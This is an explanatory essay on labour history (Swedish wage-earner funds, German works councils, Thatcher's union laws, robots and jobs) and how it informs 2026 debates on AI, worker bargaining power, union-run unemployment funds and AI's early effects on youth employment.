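Sweden also gave workers a personal reason to join a union. In the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city where it began, unions run unemployment insurance and the state subsidises it. Swedes can join an insurance fund without joining the union linked to it, but for decades most joined both. This link reduces the free-rider problem that weakens American unions, whose members lose little if they stop paying dues. It also gives workers who fear losing their jobs to machines more reason to belong to a union.

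The OECD reports that in 2024 union density was near or above 50% only in Norway and the countries with a Ghent system: Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Sweden and, in part, Belgium. Norway shows that unions can be strong without a Ghent system. But Sweden provided a fairly direct test of the system's importance in 2007, when a centre-right government sharply raised the fees for unemployment funds and ended the tax deduction for union dues. Density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. The same government reversed the fee increase in 2014, but most of the lost members never came back. Private insurance funds have also weakened the system, especially in Finland.

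### The wage-earner funds

LO was troubled that, under Swedish wage policy, shareholders benefited when workers in the most profitable companies held back their wage demands. In August 1975 Meidner, with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, proposed a remedy (Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025)). In the version LO's congress endorsed in 1976, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would each year issue new shares worth 10% to 20% of their profits to union-controlled funds.

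The money would stay in the company, but the existing owners' share of it would shrink. Suppose a company's yearly profit is 10% of its value and it hands over a fifth of that as new shares. The new shares are worth 2% of the company, so the old owners' stake falls to 1/1.02 of what it was. After *n* years they own:

(1/1.02)^n

This reaches one half after 35 years, or after about 23 years with profits of 15%. The most profitable companies would therefore pass to the unions first.

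Westerberg quotes Meidner telling a union magazine that "we want to deprive the old capital owners of their power". The plan was also meant to compensate workers for wage restraint and spread wealth more evenly. A milder scheme might have done both, but Meidner thought workers could not have real influence without ownership.

The Social Democrats lost the 1976 election after 44 years in government. Dissent's *Sweden* names the funds and nuclear power as the two new issues in the campaign. In 1978 LO and the party published a softer plan that applied only to companies with more than 500 employees. The party leader, Olof Palme, did not want to fight the 1979 election on it, so LO and the party postponed a decision until 1981.

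Employers saw the funds as a threat to the existence of private business. Westerberg (2020) describes how employers paid for publicity, research, newspapers and political donations. They also copied the labour movement's methods, and on 4 October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm.

The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982 and passed a law in December 1983 anyway, but it kept little of Meidner's plan. Five regional funds would buy shares on the stock market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop after seven years. During the debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rhyme in which he called the funds crap and complained of having to drag them this far.

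Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found in *Swedish Wage-Earner Funds* that the funds broadly met their financial targets but were too small and short-lived to give workers much influence over companies. Westerberg, who later used the funds' own archives, thinks they fell slightly short of those targets. The funds' boards were inexperienced, and many companies didn't want to deal with them.

A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds. It gave the money to research foundations and public venture capital funds rather than returning it to companies or taxpayers, partly so that no future Social Democratic government could get it back. Taking the money from these new owners would have been much harder than taking it from a government account, and American opponents of the New Deal rarely made their own changes so difficult to reverse.

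Jacobin blames the defeat on "terrified elites", and the employers' campaign was certainly large. The sociologist Shannon Ikebe disagrees about the timing. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* points out that LO had already retreated from the original plan by 1978, before the campaign was at its most intense. According to the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Why no socialism in Sweden?*, the main weakness was that the unions behind the plan were so centralised. Union officials would have controlled the shares, and it was never clear how an ordinary worker's life would change.

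Ikebe's timing is hard to dispute, although LO may have retreated in 1978 because it expected a fight. LO's share of Swedish union members also fell from 78% in 1950 to 61% in 1980, according to *Trade unions in Sweden 2025. Updated statistical data*. The white-collar unions were neutral between parties, and many of their members voted for the centre-right (Pontusson, in *Radicalization and Retreat in Swedish Social Democracy*), so the labour movement couldn't assume that its members wanted it to own their employers.

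### Works councils and board seats in Germany

German workers have some say over management through two institutions that don't depend on a strike. One is the works council, which employees can elect in any workplace with at least five staff, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer must inform the council about its plans, consult it on some matters and get its agreement on others. For example, a company needs the council's consent to install software that monitors staff. The council can't call a strike or stop the company from introducing robots. But if a new production method threatens many jobs, it can negotiate a "social plan" with severance pay or retraining. Many small firms have no council because nobody has asked for one.

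Workers also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints a company's top managers. They elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. Outside coal and steel, shareholders can still outvote them, because shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

A minority of board seats seems to add little to workers' bargaining power. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that removed the one-third rule for newly founded stock companies but kept it for older ones. Companies with worker representatives paid no higher wages than those without, and they invested more. Critics had expected worker representatives to demand higher wages and discourage investment, so the results are reassuring for owners.

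### What robots did in Germany

Germany has many more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared 402 local areas in Germany from 1994 to 2014 to find out how robots affected jobs. They had no count of robots in each area, so they predicted it from local industries. If a fifth of an area's jobs were in car-making, and German car-makers added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, the area's predicted exposure from cars was 20 per 1,000. To reduce the risk of confusing the effects of robots with those of a local boom or slump, they used robot purchases in the same industries in other rich countries.

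Total employment grew no more slowly in areas with more robots. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about 2 more jobs in other sectors, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Neither figure is clearly different from zero by the more cautious of the paper's two measures of uncertainty. American studies using the same method had found that robots reduced total employment.

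Existing workers were surprisingly secure. Over twenty years, a worker whose industry was at the 75th percentile of exposure spent 171 more days with their original employer than one at the 25th percentile. Most of that extra time was in a different occupation, usually one that was better paid and less routine. Young people would otherwise have taken about half of the lost manufacturing jobs. Many started in services instead, and more went to university.

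Average earnings hardly changed, but people who had to leave their employer lost money, while those who stayed gained. Over the twenty years, machine operators with high exposure earned less than those with low exposure, by a total of about 41% of one year's pay.

Dauth and colleagues suspect that German institutions limited the harm robots did to workers. When they split the country's regions into two halves by union density in 1993, robots reduced manufacturing employment about three times as much in the less unionized half. In the more unionized half, robots raised workers' chances of staying with their employer about twice as much. But both estimates of the job losses are imprecise, and the regions may have differed in other ways. Exports may also help explain why Germany fared better than the United States, since the new service jobs came mainly from robots in car-making.

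### Do strong unions protect everyone?

Economists call people with secure jobs insiders and people looking for such jobs outsiders. A union answers to its members, most of whom are insiders, so it may protect them from being replaced by machines by accepting that the employer will hire fewer young people.

*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) finds that as robots spread in 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019, young and less-educated people lost more industrial jobs where unions were strong than where they were weak. Industrial workers over 35 and those with degrees did best. These losses didn't lead to a matching rise in unemployment. In countries with strong unions, unemployment among less-educated people was low and changed little as robots spread, while in countries with weak unions it started higher and fell.

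This result seems to contradict the German study, in which young people lost fewer manufacturing jobs in areas with stronger unions, but the two comparisons test different things. In the 1990s sectoral agreements and dismissal law covered most German workers, including those in areas with few union members, so comparing areas misses much of what unions did. Comparing countries includes those effects, but it also reflects differences in schools, trade and welfare that are hard to control for with only 28 countries.

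Strong unions may also affect the quality of the jobs that remain. In *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, Lewandowski and Szymczak studied 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018. Robots pushed more people into part-time or temporary jobs they hadn't wanted, but the effect was smaller where unions were stronger. An earlier version, *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* (2024), finds that laws against dismissal made no difference. Such laws protect people who already have a permanent job, while a union can also bargain over the terms on which a firm hires.

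Dutch employment records suggest that stronger unions help people who lose their jobs. Workers who left a firm while it was introducing new technology took longer to find work than others who left their jobs, but the delay was shorter in industries with stronger unions. Dutch unions negotiate training funds and help for laid-off workers, which may explain the difference.

Robots can also weaken the unions that might soften their effects on workers. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) found that in 15 western European countries, the share of workers in unions fell more in regions with more robots. Jobs moved from unionised industries to others, while the share within the automating industries showed no clear decline. Technology therefore reduced union membership in Europe, but sectoral agreements could still cover workers in the growing industries.

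### Britain changes the law

Britain is the closest European parallel to the United States. More than half of its employees belonged to unions in 1979. Strikes that winter by lorry drivers, hospital staff, refuse collectors and gravediggers turned many voters against unions, and in May they elected Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives.

Her government changed the law in stages. From 1980 strikers could lawfully picket only their own workplace. The 1906 act had protected unions from damages claims, but a 1982 act removed that protection for strikes that broke the new rules. From 1984 a union also had to hold a secret ballot before a strike to keep its protection. By 1990 the law had banned sympathy strikes and ended legal support for the closed shop.

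Ballots before strikes were popular, including with many union members, and are hard to object to. Other changes got less attention but did more to reduce the share of workers covered by collective agreements. In 1980 the British government repealed a rule that let unions make employers match the going rate in their industry. In 1993 it abolished most of the wages councils, which had set minimum pay in trades with weak unions. The OECD counts Britain among the countries where such reforms caused a steep fall in coverage.

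The decisive strike began in March 1984, after the state-owned coal industry announced plans to close about 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs. Miners had won in 1972 and 1974 by cutting off coal to power stations. This time the government had built up large stocks of coal, and power stations could burn more oil. The union's president, Arthur Scargill, refused to hold a national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The union no longer controlled the coal supply, so it could not use power cuts to force a deal. Its members returned to work after a year, without an agreement.

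The new strike laws played only a small part in this defeat. The worst legal damage came when miners sued their own union for calling a strike without the ballot its rules required, which led a court to seize the union's funds. But the defeat discouraged other unions, much as the firing of air traffic controllers had in the United States.

Economists disagree about how much the laws reduced union membership. Richard Freeman and Jeffrey Pelletier attributed most of the fall in Britain's union density between 1980 and 1986 to the laws, and pointed out that unions held up better in Ireland, which had a similar economy. But in the same years British unemployment passed three million and manufacturing lost a large part of its workforce, so the separate effect of the laws is hard to measure. The laws probably mattered more in the following years, when most new workplaces opened without a union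 and stayed that way.

Labour governments from 1997 kept most of these laws, though they added a national minimum wage and a way for unions to win recognition. The Employment Rights Act of December 2025 goes further by repealing most of a 2016 law that had made strike ballots harder to win and cutting the notice unions must give of a strike from 14 days to 10. It also gives unions a way to enter workplaces and talk to staff, and provides for a body to negotiate pay and conditions across adult social care in England. The ban on sympathy strikes and the requirement to hold a ballot before striking remain. The social care body may prove the most important change, because it would restore bargaining for a whole industry where few workers belong to a union.

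### Decline and inequality in Sweden and Germany

German unions lost ground without anti-union laws like Thatcher's. *Unions and employers' associations in Germany* (Schnabel, 2025) reports that fewer than half of German employees now work under a collective agreement, although agreements still influence pay for about three in four. The system relies on employers' consent, and many firms left their employers' association or took a form of membership that doesn't bind them to its agreements. After reunification in 1990, wages in eastern Germany rose much faster than productivity, which gave struggling firms there a strong reason to leave.

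From the 1990s many of the agreements also became looser, letting a company pay less or change its hours to save jobs, often with the works council's approval. Supporters credit this flexibility with helping German industry recover, but pay at the bottom fell behind. By 2010 more than one worker in five earned less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage, the usual definition of low pay. In 2015 Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, setting a pay floor that unions could no longer secure for these workers.

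Swedish unions have kept their bargaining coverage, but they can't always make an employer sign a collective agreement. In October 2023 mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops went on strike for one. Dockers refused to unload Tesla's cars, and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates. Such action would be illegal in Britain and mostly illegal in the United States. Two years later Tesla still hadn't signed. It had brought in replacement workers, and it could afford to lose far more money in Sweden than a local firm could.

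Sweden has no legal minimum wage, but its unions negotiate entry-level pay that is high compared with typical wages. Many economists think this high entry-level pay makes it harder for immigrants with little schooling to find a first job, though language barriers and discrimination matter too.

Sweden's Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits has risen from about 0.20 in the early 1980s to nearly 0.30, still well below the American figure. Central wage bargaining broke down in the 1980s, and pay gaps widened somewhat even though bargaining by industry survived. Less generous benefits and lower taxes on wealth also increased inequality. But much of the rise came from dividends and capital gains, which go mainly to people at the top. Wage bargaining can't do much about income from shares, which was the problem Meidner had tried to solve in 1975.

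## How is this history used in AI policy?

*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal as precedents. One of its 20 ideas is a Public Wealth Fund that would own shares on behalf of every American. Meidner had also proposed collective ownership of shares, which Swedish companies would hand to union-run funds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the paper's ideas to the New Deal in an interview, according to Fortune (2026).

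OpenAI draws on that period to argue, in a passage that Gardels quotes, that earlier technologies eventually made people richer but "required proactive political choices" to spread the gains. Few historians would disagree, although British wages began to rise before workers had won much political power. It is harder to say who made those choices and why.

### OpenAI's main proposals

The wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's paper leaves open who would pay for it. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay this tax and the fund never sold any, then after *n* years the other owners would hold this fraction of each company:

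(1/1.025)^n

It reaches one half after about 28 years, sooner than the 35 years Meidner's plan would take with profits of 10%. OpenAI presents the fund as a source of income and not as a way to control companies, which might make owners less hostile. But shares usually carry votes, and somebody would have to cast them. A yearly payment would also give citizens a reason to defend the fund. Sweden's wage-earner funds paid nothing directly to ordinary Swedes, so they had little to lose when the government abolished the funds.

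OpenAI also suggests shifting taxes from labour to capital, because payroll taxes pay for Social Security and unemployment insurance. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) quotes its options, which include higher taxes on company profits, on top earners' capital gains and on "sustained AI-driven returns", as well as taxes on automated labour. If national income grew from 100 to 120 while the labour share fell from 52% to 40%, wages would fall from 52 to 48, and a 10% payroll tax would raise 4.8 instead of 5.2. Higher taxes on capital would also reverse some of the cuts Congress has made since the 1960s, but OpenAI doesn't propose any rates.

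To counter policy drift, the paper proposes a safety net that expands automatically when measures of disruption pass a set threshold. The government would then provide larger unemployment benefits, emergency cash, training vouchers and wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when someone takes a lower-paid job. The extra help would end as conditions improved. Congress would have to vote only once, so a later filibuster couldn't delay the money.

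Axios points out that Congress can act quickly without such a trigger, as it did with the bank bailout of 2008 and pandemic relief in 2020. But those crises were sudden and frightened almost everyone. Handloom weavers lost their livelihoods over decades, and Parliament never treated it as an emergency. If AI replaces workers one occupation at a time, Congress may not treat it as an emergency either.

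OpenAI wants workers to have a formal say in how employers use AI. It also suggests that employers and unions try a 32-hour week without a pay cut. These trials would be voluntary, whereas the Fair Labor Standards Act made employers pay extra for long hours.

### Results without power?

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that OpenAI wants the gains organised workers made in the 1930s without the worker power that secured them. The essay cites the killing of strikers at Homestead in 1892, Ludlow in 1914 and Republic Steel in 1937. It also notes that OpenAI's paper describes what unions obtain for workers but never mentions collective bargaining. OpenAI instead invited comments by email, offered research grants of up to $100,000 and planned discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

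A strong objection to the worker-voice proposal is that the company unions of 1933 and 1934 also gave workers a formal voice, but no independent organisation to back up a complaint if the company rejected it.

The essay is less reliable on the rest of the New Deal. It calls Social Security the minimum that capital could offer to prevent an armed revolution, but unions were still small in the early 1930s, and the 1934 election and the plans of Roosevelt's officials also helped produce the law. The essay also says that no American company has ever shared productivity gains voluntarily, but Ford roughly doubled its basic pay to $5 a day in 1914, without a union, because so many workers were quitting. That raise still depended on workers being able to find other jobs.

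The essay's best point about the wealth fund is that OpenAI commits none of its own shares or revenue. Norway built its fund by taxing oil profits at about 78%, and Alaska's constitution sets aside a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which is a fair reason to leave out tax rates and thresholds, but it could have pledged shares or revenue without waiting for Congress. Tech Policy Press makes a similar complaint about a proposal to help workers start businesses that run on AI, calling it "a product pitch, not a policy".

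### Was the New Deal a good model at all?

Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, thinks OpenAI has chosen a bad precedent. In CEI's *Welcome to the Machine*, he argues that the Progressive Era and the New Deal "entrenched bureaucracy, distorted markets" and left costs that Americans still pay. He expects temporary benefits to become permanent and partnerships between government and AI companies to protect the largest firms. He would rather Congress override excessive state rules, ensure data centres get enough electricity, and stop Washington from subsidising the technologies it prefers.

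Some of the history supports him. Price-fixing under the National Industrial Recovery Act is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's proposal that policymakers and AI companies decide together how to pay for the wealth fund. Another New Deal law, passed in 1938, gave a federal board control over air fares, which fell after Congress ended that control in 1978.

But Crews treats the New Deal as a single policy and doesn't estimate how much harm it did. His prediction about temporary benefits fits unemployment insurance badly, since Congress let the extra pandemic payments expire in 2021.

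### Union-run unemployment funds

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez has a more specific use for this history. Hertel-Fernandez wants unions to run part of the unemployment insurance system, which he thinks would repair the safety net and rebuild unions together. His "Solidarity Insurance" would work as follows:

1. The government certifies unions and other worker organisations to run funds.
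2. Someone who loses a job chooses between the state's fund and a certified one.
3. The state transfers enough money to the chosen fund to cover that person's benefits. The money comes from employers' and workers' payroll contributions and a federal subsidy.
4. The fund pays the benefits, helps the person look for work and offers retraining.
5. Its staff can also explain labour rights and how to organise a union at the next job.

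The proposal would also make benefits more generous. *Solidarity Insurance*, published by PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, sets a target of 60% of previous wages for at least six months. A tax on AI platforms would fund extra benefits for people displaced by AI. Strikers could also claim benefits, as could people who quit because their working conditions had become much worse, for example through AI monitoring. Similar reforms might raise employers' average cost from 0.6% of wages to about 2%, or from $300 to $1,000 a year for a worker on $50,000.

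The plan borrows from the Ghent system, but it also has an American precedent. Hertel-Fernandez's *A Solidarity Net, Not a Safety Net* describes how the CIO told its unions in 1937 to set up unemployment committees. In Schenectady, New York, laid-off members reported to the union's office, which filled in their applications and followed up on late cheques. The CIO also used this work to recruit unemployed people who had never belonged to a union.

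A recent programme in Maine tested a small part of the idea by paying unions and other groups to help people apply for benefits. Hertel-Fernandez found that more people got benefits, and got them faster and with less stress. He is more cautious about whether they became more interested in organising, which matters most for the plan. The programme also didn't test whether these groups could run a fund, which is much harder than helping with forms.

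Timing could also be a problem. Swedes usually join a fund while they have a job. Under Hertel-Fernandez's plan, many people would choose a fund only after losing their job, when they no longer have an employer to bargain with. They might take the benefits and never join a union.

Certification would also need strict audits, as the mismanagement of the coal miners' fund showed. Employers would object to paying for benefits that help their workers strike, though the benefits are partly meant to let workers afford to do so.

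Hertel-Fernandez thinks a sympathetic president could start carrying out the proposal without Congress by having the Labor Department reinterpret the Social Security Act. The next president could reverse that just as quickly. In a poll by Blue Rose Research and the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

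### Bargaining for a whole industry

An AI agreement with a single company is vulnerable to cheaper competitors, as the coal fund was. American car-making also moved towards states with weak unions. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* reports that the Midwest has lost more than 200,000 car jobs since the start of the century, while the South has gained more than 60,000. It argues that common standards would have reduced the incentive to move. Such standards would have done less about imports or factories in Mexico.

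The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* contrasts sectoral bargaining with standards boards. A board's worker and employer representatives usually recommend pay and conditions to the government, which makes the final decision. Officials normally choose the board's members, so workers have less control over who speaks for them.

The United States has tried wage boards before, under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which created industry committees that raised minimum pay in low-wage industries such as textiles. Congress disbanded the committees in the late 1940s as part of a deal for a higher national minimum wage. Inflation could erode that minimum, and the committees were no longer there to keep adjusting pay. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* proposes state boards that would regularly review pay floors in light of productivity.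 Low-paid workers could then get part of the gain from new machines without waiting for another law.

Sectoral bargaining is newer in American law, and so far only ride-hailing drivers have it. The state laws require companies such as Uber and Lyft to give the state a list of their drivers. A union that signs up 5% to 10% of drivers, depending on the state, gets the list. With support from 25% to 50%, it can become the representative of every driver in the state. The resulting agreement covers all companies and drivers if the state approves it. Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026, so it is too early to know what it will win.

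Federal law still blocks such state systems for most other private-sector workers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, by Patrick Oakford, calls on Congress to let states set up systems for bargaining over AI with several employers at once.

Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, warns in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026) against loosening federal control of labour law. She points out that Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do, and could use the freedom this would give states to weaken unions. She would instead have the labour board grant workers' requests for multi-employer bargaining unless an employer proves it is impossible. Oakford's exception for AI is narrower than the changes Rhinehart fears most. But as AI spreads through ordinary work, it will become harder to separate bargaining over AI from bargaining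 over pay and staffing.

Supporters of sectoral bargaining also have to solve the free-rider problem, since workers get the agreed standards whether or not they pay dues. The Economic Policy Institute thinks unions probably need to organise many more workers before large-scale sectoral bargaining can succeed in the United States. This is a serious obstacle to using it to respond to AI, because Ramamurti points out in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that the industries most exposed to AI tend to have the fewest union members.

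### Repairing the Wagner Act

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and two other groups, starts with existing labour law. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need a union to get protection. Unions have already won AI clauses in Hollywood, on the docks and in newsrooms, so the paper is partly a plan to help more workers do the same.

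Its main proposal is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which responds to specific weaknesses in the Wagner Act. Under the bill, companies and their executives could have to pay penalties for breaking labour law, as well as lost wages. The bill would also give new unions a process for reaching a first contract, stop employers from making workers attend anti-union meetings, and change the rules on who counts as a contractor. It would not create sectoral bargaining. Equitable Growth cites a Center for American Progress estimate that the PRO Act, sectoral bargaining and other policies could together more than double the number of workers with a union contract.

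*There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* (In These Times, December 2026) urges unions to press the incoming Democratic Congress to pass the bill. But the filibuster remains and Trump could veto the bill, so for now a vote would mainly show which members support it.

### Conservative proposals

Some conservatives also want workers to have more say over AI, but not mainly through traditional unions. In an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank, former machinists' union leader Marty Manley argues that American unions often resist new technology because they bargain with one company at a time, and the company fears falling behind its rivals. His remedies include worker seats on company boards, elected works councils, wage boards and more apprenticeships.

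Works councils would need a change in US law, because the Wagner Act's ban on company unions stops employers from funding such bodies. In 2024 Marco Rubio and JD Vance, then Republican senators, sponsored a bill to allow works councils. Manley wants safeguards against a return of company unions. In Germany, strong unions and legal rights support the councils. A council in an American office with no union would have much less support if management ignored it.

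Board seats might give workers early warning of an employer's plans for AI, but Manley acknowledges that they don't seem to raise pay.

American Compass takes a similar position to Hertel-Fernandez on unemployment insurance. Its *Fund Worker-Led Benefits and Training Providers* would let worker-controlled organisations deliver benefits with money from employers and the government. These organisations would have to be voluntary and stay out of politics. The ban on political activity answers the objection that public money would help unions campaign for Democrats, but it would also rule out much of the work of the CIO's committees, which pressed Congress and the states for more generous relief.

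### Data centres divide the unions

American unions don't agree on what they want from the AI industry. Construction workers gain from the data-centre boom, whatever AI later does to office jobs. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. An electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

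Construction unions have therefore campaigned against state bans on new data centres. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes an alliance of construction unions and businesses that wants lighter "common-sense" rules. The president of an office workers' union, whose members face replacement, has called on all unions to oppose data centres. In Nevada, some unions want more data centres and others want a moratorium, but *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that this disagreement has not yet caused a major split.

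Several unions have also made agreements with AI companies. In March 2026, a federation of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train workers. In April, it announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, and its president doesn't support a national moratorium on data centres. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* notes that Microsoft promised the AFL-CIO in 2023 to stay neutral when its employees organise. Neutrality is more directly useful to unions because it removes one of the main obstacles to a union election, but workers have no legal right to it.

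The split resembles the 1930s quarrel between the AFL's craft unions and the CIO, when skilled workers with secure positions had less reason to take risks for everyone else. One difference is that some union members now earn their living by building equipment that could replace other members, whereas the craft unions weren't building the assembly lines that weakened their trades. The industrial workers' jobs in the 1930s also didn't depend on stopping construction.

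Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could help unite the labour movement by using their position to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. These unions have some leverage because AI companies are in a hurry and need skilled electricians. But it fades when construction ends, since running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. The unions would also have to risk their own members' work to help people in other industries, and American law bans many of the secondary boycotts that once made such help effective.

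### The AI industry's campaigns

AI companies and their investors have become large political donors. A group called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune reports that the group campaigned against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit, has accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics while California debated a similar law. OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode.

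The industry's other aim is to replace or block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have blocked such laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small firms. But some state laws and proposals deal with hiring software and staff monitoring. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* argues that stopping them would leave workers exposed while employers decide how to use the technology.

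The campaign against the 1978 labour law bill is a useful comparison because business groups won by keeping a weak law in place. If states can't regulate AI and Congress doesn't, employers can likewise set the terms for most workers without winning another vote. Spending heavily against one sponsor of a law may also discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar ones.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The manufacturers of 1947 and the right-to-work campaigns wanted to limit unions, whereas the RAISE Act concerns the safety of powerful AI models and has little to do with pay or bargaining. AI companies want to reduce the freedom of states, which right-to-work campaigners wanted to expand. The AI industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, and OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital.

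Public opinion is also different now. The Taft-Hartley Act followed an unpopular wave of strikes, whereas in 2026 about seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area, and several measures against them succeeded in the November elections. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organiser Stephen Lerner urges unions to join this opposition. Joining could bring unions allies they have lacked for decades, but stopping a local data centre wouldn't by itself give anyone a union contract or a share of AI profits.

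## Would workers still have leverage if AI could do most jobs?

In June 1821 David Ricardo wrote to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch, who had just argued in print that better machinery could never reduce the demand for labour. McCulloch had taken this view from Ricardo, who had since abandoned it. In the letter, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work, there would be "no demand for labor" and nobody "would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

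Ricardo used an extreme case to support his argument about cotton, and that case is now the main objection to treating labour history as a guide to AI. The strikers at Flint could force General Motors to negotiate because it couldn't make cars without them. But a strike does an employer little harm if machines can carry on with the work.

### What the employer earns without the worker

The earlier wage formula, r + b(y − r), assumed that an employer earns nothing if there is no agreement. Let m be what the employer would earn without the worker, after paying for whatever replaces them. The gain from working together is then smaller, and the formula becomes:

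wage = r + b(y − m − r)

In the earlier example, a worker with a new machine helped to produce 150 (y) and could get 40 elsewhere (r). The wage now depends on how well the employer could manage alone:

| Employer's earnings without the worker, m | Gain from working together | Wage if b = 0.2 | Wage if b = 0.5 | Wage if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 62 | 95 | 139 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 85 |
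| 105 | 5 | 41 | 42.5 | 44.5 |

When m is 105, the employer will pay at most 45, because that is what the worker adds to what the machine earns alone. Even a union that secured the whole gain would raise the wage only 5 above the worker's outside option of 40. A minimum wage of 50 would end the job. Once m is above 110, the worker adds less than 40, so no wage would be acceptable to both the worker and the employer.

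Even if AI can do a job, m may not be high, because running AI costs money. Suppose AI could bring in 105 without the worker, but it needs computing power that other firms would pay 60 to use. Then m is 45, and a worker with b = 0.5 earns 72.5. This is why some economists expect people to keep jobs that AI could do better, at least while computing power is scarce. Cheaper computing would raise m and reduce the worker's leverage.

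### Has AI begun to replace workers?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so low unemployment isn't bringing the real raises it brought in the late 1990s. An ageing population and lower immigration also affect these totals, so they are a poor guide to AI's effects.

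Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

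Employers made this change mainly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing many more of them or cutting base pay. The gap appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks. If AI is the cause, unions will find it hard to respond, because people who haven't been hired can't strike and aren't helped by contracts that protect existing staff. Robots had a similar effect on young people in German manufacturing.

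But AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as an early warning, not as a measure of AI's effect. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education. It is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites research in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after controlling for remote work, although the payroll gap remains after a similar check. It also cites a study that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of young people's difficulties to a slower economy and a skills mismatch.

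*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no clear difference in payroll between American industries more and less exposed to AI up to early 2026. It adds that this result is consistent with AI having no effect, but also with AI spreading slowly and having so far changed only who gets hired.

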